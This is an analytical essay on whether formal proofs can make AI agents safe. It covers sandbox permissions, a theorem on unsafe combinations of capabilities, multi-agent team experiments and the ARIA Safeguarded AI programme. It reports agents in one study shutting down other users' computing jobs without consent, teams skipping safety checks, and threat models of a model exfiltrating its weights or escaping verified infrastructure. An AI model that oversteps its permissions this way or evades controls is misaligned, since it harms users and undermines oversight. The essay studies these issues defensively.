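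After the approval, the agent can use the same permission to upload a correct description or a false one. The operator could add a rule that the version number must match the code, and prove that the supervisor enforces it. As with the drone's gate, each such rule excludes one kind of harm that somebody has thought of. The operator cannot add such a rule for "the description is not misleading", because nobody has formally specified it.

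Permission proofs are still useful because they hold even if the agent is malicious or an attacker has taken control of it. An agent that cannot reach the payroll file cannot leak it, however it was trained. These proofs belong to the second step of the argument, while the fourth step addresses whether the actions the agent can still take are harmless.

Agents in different sandboxes can together do things that none of them could do alone. For example, if one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, and another can read that folder and publish web pages, together they can publish the records. The *OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, written by a developer called zredlined, lists reasoning across sandboxes as later work.

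### Spera's theorem

Spera (2026) generalizes such cases into a theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is an ability to transform information, such as by querying a database or generating text. Rules specify which capabilities together produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything one can obtain from *A* by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

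The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule:

- *u*₁: read customer records
- *u*₂: publish web pages
- *f*: publish customer records (forbidden)
- Rule: *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*

Then cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, so each agent is safe alone. But cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the pair is unsafe. This failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, the pair could obtain only what at least one of the agents could obtain alone.

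The proof is correct, but Spera concedes that the mathematical observation was already familiar from logic programming and computer security research. The title overstates the theorem, which shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole when nobody checks how they combine. This leaves open composition with a side condition, which is what contracts provide.

Spera's own paper contains such a condition: a team is safe if and only if its combined capabilities include no minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one capability is removed. Even this is more than one team requires, because computing the closure of the combined capabilities answers the question directly, in time proportional to the size of the rules. (Spera also claims that it is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable, to decide whether a given set is minimal unsafe. That must be a mistake unless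 P = NP, since one can compute the closure of the set and then of the set without each capability in turn. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard, because there may be exponentially many.)

How far the result applies to real systems depends on three simplifications:

- *Capabilities pool completely.* The model has no channels, so two agents on unconnected machines count as unsafe even if the records can never get from one to the other. Isolation therefore makes the model too pessimistic.
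- *Capabilities last forever.* Alice's cached permission was a problem only because it outlived the policy, and the model cannot express this.
- *Capabilities are all or nothing.* An agent that can send email either has that capability or lacks it, whatever the email contains.

Rules with several prerequisites are common. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6 percent of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, mostly by an automatic method. A repeat on two other collections was still pending. The figure measures how often capabilities combine, and Spera does not present it as a rate of unsafe combinations. A dependency can be harmless, as when booking a ticket requires both a flight price and a visa check.

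### Does safe behaviour carry over to teams?

The theorem concerns what a group of agents could do, while two experiments from autumn 2026 measured what groups did when each agent was a model that its developer had trained to behave safely.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software should catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating *n* of the 100 test patients costs an average of 500 + 35*n* dollars per patient. Of those patients, 28 have sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95 percent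 goal, costs at least $1,445 per patient, but a $1,000 budget allows only 14 treatments, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The other job was to recommend 50 news articles when the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. For the sepsis job, the score is the share of cases caught. For the news job, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination about 30 times.

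| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |

A gap of 59 points means about 16 more missed cases out of 28. The most capable model had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other, so neither testing the single agent nor testing the team on another job would have predicted the result.

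In the sepsis teams, each programmer tended to finish the assigned module and leave the rest alone. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they noticed. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This suggests that the behaviours caused much of the gap but does not prove it, since runs with more testing may differ in other ways, and the same adjustment explained much less of the gap on the news job.

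The evidence on remedies is stronger because the researchers assigned them. On the sepsis job, naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's score by 26 points. A written safety specification raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The agents had known the safety goal from the start, so the problem was that no one was responsible for checking the assembled system against it, a check that engineers also omit when they verify only components.

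All the models in this study came from one company, and in both jobs "safe" meant favouring one of two conflicting goals. The results don't show that teams pursue harmful aims.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. In 77 scenarios, either one agent acted for everybody or each person had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages. They shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings were:

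| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished work, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | value of merged code, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often. Some of the other models did even worse in separate teams. At the clinic, when facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's score fell from 93 to 57 percent.

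These are mostly measures of performance, and only nine of the scenarios involved a safety-related request, such as eating early because of medication. Some of the behaviour is closer to a safety problem. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so they would usually have scored higher on a measure of the group's performance.

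The gap can be avoided. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 teams at the clinic reached 95 percent, well above the single agent. For group orders, much of the trouble came from stale information. The request had nearly always been sent before another agent completed the order, but that agent had often not yet received it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout while the agent had unread messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule.

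That rule is ordinary software with an exact specification, so engineers could prove that no agent checks out with unread messages, but they could not prove that an agent will act on a message it has read. In 27 percent of those reruns, the request was still not met.

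## The dispute over whether proofs can make AI safe

The fourth step of the argument, from a proved property to safety in the world, is especially hard for AI because people want to rule out harms that nobody has defined exactly. Some researchers still argue that proofs could guarantee the safety of very capable AI systems. Their critics think such guarantees are out of reach for the threats that matter most.

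### The case for proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They write that such a system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. Tests can reveal flaws but cannot show that there are none.

They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states. If there is no proof that it is safe, some sequence of events makes it unsafe, and a capable attacker may find that sequence.

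The argument is correct for a mathematical description of a computer, but the proof may be too long to find. Even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so a usable proof needs a shortcut such as an invariant. The theorem also does not apply to anything the description leaves out, such as the processor cache in the attack on Google's cloud.

In the design that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, chips run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI may write both the program and the proof. People have to trust the specification, the hardware and a proof checker of a few hundred lines. Secure hardware would control other machines in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones:

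| Stage | Proposed safeguard | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AI produces only designs that are provably safe for people | how a molecule affects the human body |
| Computing | chips run only certified programs | whether the certificate is valid |
| Synthesis | DNA machines operate only with a proof of safety | what a DNA sequence can do |
| Release | drones fly only with a proof of safety | what the drone carries and where it is going |

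Checking a certificate is an ordinary computing problem. The other safeguards depend on facts about biology or the drone's surroundings, so a proof about them needs a mathematical description of those facts.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) sets out a general method for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee rests on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* either proves that the system meets the specification in the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to.

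One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. To prevent the release of a pathogen, the three parts would need roughly the following:

- *World model:* whether a sequence can produce a working virus or toxin, what that does to human cells, and how it spreads from person to person.
- *Safety specification:* a definition of harm and a maximum acceptable risk. It must also require the system to accept useful sequences, because a machine that rejects everything is safe but useless.
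- *Verifier:* evidence that the risk from each accepted sequence is below the maximum, whatever the customer claims to want it for.

The maximum error rate has to be extremely low because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the system wrongly accepts 1 percent of harmful sequences, someone who submits 100 independent variants has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. With an error rate of one in a million, the chance is 0.01 percent. An attacker who learns from each rejection will have a higher chance of success in both cases.

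Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that developers train on data and cannot inspect ranks near the bottom. A model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proven to correctly simplify the laws of physics ranks higher still. Engineers can use a higher-ranked model for a sensor than for the people around it.

When nobody can predict what people will do, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must cover. For example, it might let a pedestrian walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. This avoids the need for a detailed theory of pedestrians, but the set must not be too large. If the model lets other drivers do anything, no proof can guarantee that a car will avoid a collision, because another driver could hit it even while it is parked. If the model excludes reckless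 drivers, the proof doesn't cover them.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, that bound is about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. They therefore suggest monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, switching to a backup controller if any appear, and verifying the system for a limited period at a time.

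Proponents of safety proofs have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI system that could carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. The third answer is the weakest, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every plan in advance.

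### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would soon produce strong guarantees against major AI threats. His most basic objection is that a proof is about symbols, whereas people want to know what happens in the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to check that the landing software contained no internal bugs. But about half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of that risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50 percent to 40 percent.

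Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models or measure what goes into them. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can develop over years. Even a perfect model would have to start from measurements of a body's actual state. When scientists at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

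Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. They propose inferring that state from data and allowing generously for uncertainty. This is reasonable, but a model this cautious may make it impossible to show that a useful new sequence is safe.

Some harms are also hard to specify. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it as showing a different event, so no rule about the photograph alone can separate information from misinformation.

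Even with a valid proof about a DNA machine's design, a buyer still has to know that the machine on the bench matches the design and has no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. A user of an online chatbot cannot even see which program is answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which companies would resist and which could itself create security risks. This objection applies even to simple properties, as with the circuit board that dropped memory writes.

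### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson, in a long public exchange, is that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify existing ones. Amazon did something similar when it moved its isolation logic into a small component. An untrusted AI system can then produce a design and a proof, and a trusted checker can reject the design if the proof fails.

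He also objects that simulation is not the only way to prove something about a physical system. For example, a weight on an ideal spring has the energy

- *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. This energy never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so ½*kx*² ≤ *E*, and *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If *k* is 8 newtons per metre and *E* is 4 joules, the weight stays within 1 metre of its resting point forever.

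The energy is an invariant, like the range of hours on the digital clock, and it makes simulation unnecessary. Dickson is therefore wrong to suggest that only a complete simulation could support a prediction about a virus. But Omohundro's method works only if someone finds a suitable invariant, and there is no obvious one for a virus in a human body. When another critic made a similar point about neural networks, Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict but said that one can still put constraints on them.

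A second example concerned bridges. Omohundro suggested writing engineers' reliable design rules in Lean so that an AI system could prove that its design follows them. A critic replied that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could follow every rule, exploit whatever the rules leave out, and still prove that the design complies. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand powerful adversaries. This is a serious concession because he and Tegmark want proofs mainly as a defence against adversaries.

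An older doubt, from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Omohundro replies that the known laws have passed every test under everyday conditions, and that the remaining puzzles concern extremes such as black holes. He is probably right that this is not the main weakness, because the attacks on processors described earlier exploited well-understood physics that the software proofs had left out.

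On DNA, Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet tell whether a sequence was harmful. He proposed instead that a machine should make a sequence only if an authority has approved it with a digital signature. This is much easier to prove than "the machine makes nothing harmful", because it requires no model of the human body. But several other things must be true before it prevents the release of a pathogen:

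- The authority recognises harmful sequences and refuses to sign them.
- Nobody steals the signing key.
- Nobody can join approved pieces into something harmful.
- The machine matches its verified design, and its sensors detect tampering and erase its keys.
- Attackers cannot get a machine without these controls. Omohundro himself complained that such machines were on sale for a few thousand dollars.

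The condition about approved pieces is another composition problem. The proof doesn't establish any of the five conditions, but it is still useful because it makes the authority's decision hard for a customer to bypass.

### The collision-avoidance proof

Another participant cited ACAS X as evidence that engineers can already verify physical systems. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a proof about it in 2015.

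A reader of the paper pointed out that the proof covered only part of the problem. The researchers had used simulations to examine many of the issues the proof exposed. Their model also assumed that aircraft follow the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults.

A simplified calculation shows how safety can depend on such an assumption. Suppose two aircraft at the same height will meet in 20 seconds. The system tells one pilot to climb at 8 metres per second, and the aircraft must pass at least 100 metres apart vertically. If the pilot starts climbing after 5 seconds, the separation is 15 × 8 = 120 metres. If the pilot starts after 10 seconds, it is only 80 metres. The instruction is safe only if the pilot reacts within 7.5 seconds, and no proof about the software can establish that the pilot will.

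ACAS X is evidence that proofs have a place in physical systems, but it does not show that anyone can prove the outcome of a flight. Omohundro accepted that engineers would for some time have to combine components with proven properties in unproven ways, and said that each unproven aspect was a potential vulnerability. He then asked whether anything prevents people from modelling a whole system and combining the properties of its parts. One obstacle is that some definitions of secrecy can hold for each component but fail for the combined system. For ACAS X, the difficulty is that a model of the whole system would have to include pilots and engines.

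### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs, but he expected no comparable help with modelling and specification before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), when it would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026. Omohundro's optimism about proofs was justified, as Claude's 180 million lines and DeepMind's work on Signal show. Easier proofs do not answer Dickson's main objections, however, because he never argued that proofs were the difficulty.

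Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, was supposed to test more of the method. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, started it under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA originally aimed to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency wanted guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

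In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the programme's plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million meant for the team went instead to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The projects were meant to show how AI could be deployed with far less risk than through a general-purpose chat interface. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters because a gatekeeper controls only the AI systems that people choose to put behind it.

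Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. These decisions mean that the programme is no longer trying to prove the point that Dickson disputed. They do not show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible, because ARIA's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement.

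Work on world models continues in a more modest form. Some of ARIA's researchers are developing a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the medicine supply chain and built mathematical models of it. Such models can be useful, but deliveries are far easier to predict than the behavior of an unfamiliar virus.

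For fields such as epidemiology and climate science, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If a model assumes that each infected person infects two others, when the true number is three, then starting from one case it predicts 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection instead of 59,049. Anyone relying on a proof based on this model would badly underestimate the danger.

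Specifications have improved less than proofs, as Claude's inaccurate model of etcd showed. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and the programme funds tools that help people review them. Ammann also lists the open problem of how someone who did not produce a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them. Dickson used his DNA machine to raise the same problem.

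### A narrower claim about infrastructure

Much of what the proponents want does not depend on a model of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro's goals include computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials, programs that get only the access they need, and chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. In the exchange with Dickson, Omohundro described such uses as the main aim. These properties concern what the equipment allows, and they can hold even if the AI system running on it is malicious.

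Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a good example. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the only network connection out of the data centre passes through a verified gateway that lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the weights over the network then takes at least 1,000 days, even if the model controls every computer inside. If a thief can compress them to a quarter of their size, copying them still takes at least 250 days, which gives the owners time to notice.

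This guarantee has to be composed too. If engineers add a second gateway with the same limit, both gateways meet their specifications, but the minimum time to move a given amount of data out halves. A limit for the whole data centre has to cover all its gateways together, and isolation has to rule out other exits, such as someone carrying out a disk. The limit also does not make the permitted traffic harmless, since a gigabyte can hold a lot of malicious software.

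Chips that need regular permission have the same weakness as Alice's cached access to the payroll file. If each permission lasts an hour, a chip may keep running for up to an hour after the authority stops issuing permissions. A shorter period stops the chip sooner but makes it depend more on its connection to the authority.

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once ran over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. The firewall's job is much easier to specify than "prevent AI from harming people", and it would also protect against human attackers.

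The narrower claim is well supported. seL4 withstood professional attackers, Amazon has deployed a partly verified isolation engine, and engineers can prove limits on an agent's permissions. But these results do not establish that AI is safe overall. One critic told Omohundro that a hostile AI system could build its own equipment outside the verified infrastructure. Omohundro called this a potentially huge problem and said his own designs for lasting safety require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. That requirement is as much political as technical, and it looks unlikely to be met if countries cannot even agree on gatekeepers.

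### What each side would accept as evidence

Dickson expects verification to keep making software more reliable and to help make self-driving cars safer. To change his mind about the larger claim, someone would have to produce a strong guarantee about how a machine behaves in the physical world. He also invited examples of a probabilistic guarantee that is well short of certain but still useful against a major AI threat. The data-centre limit suggests one possible example, since a gateway that reliably delays theft for months is useful even if it cannot prevent theft forever. Dickson could fairly object that this guarantee still depends on someone having inspected the building.

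Tegmark and Omohundro ask their opponents to explain in detail how any other approach would guarantee success, and they do not accept successful tests as an answer. This demand is too strong, because if nobody can guarantee safety, the lack of a guaranteed alternative does not show that proofs will work. Dalrymple and colleagues are more open to evidence. They accept bounds on probability as well as proofs, and treat it as an empirical question whether understandable world models are easier to build than AI systems that people can understand directly. A fair test would be to publish a world model for a limited field, let outsiders search for cases it gets wrong, and check whether its stated uncertainty covers them.

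ARIA's 2026 funding call supports one group of teams to build and verify security-critical components and another to attack them. If the attackers succeed, it will be important to know whether they broke a proved property, exploited a false assumption or caused harm that the specification allowed. If they fail, the case for verified infrastructure will be stronger, but the result will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a pathogen well enough to prove that a sequence is safe.
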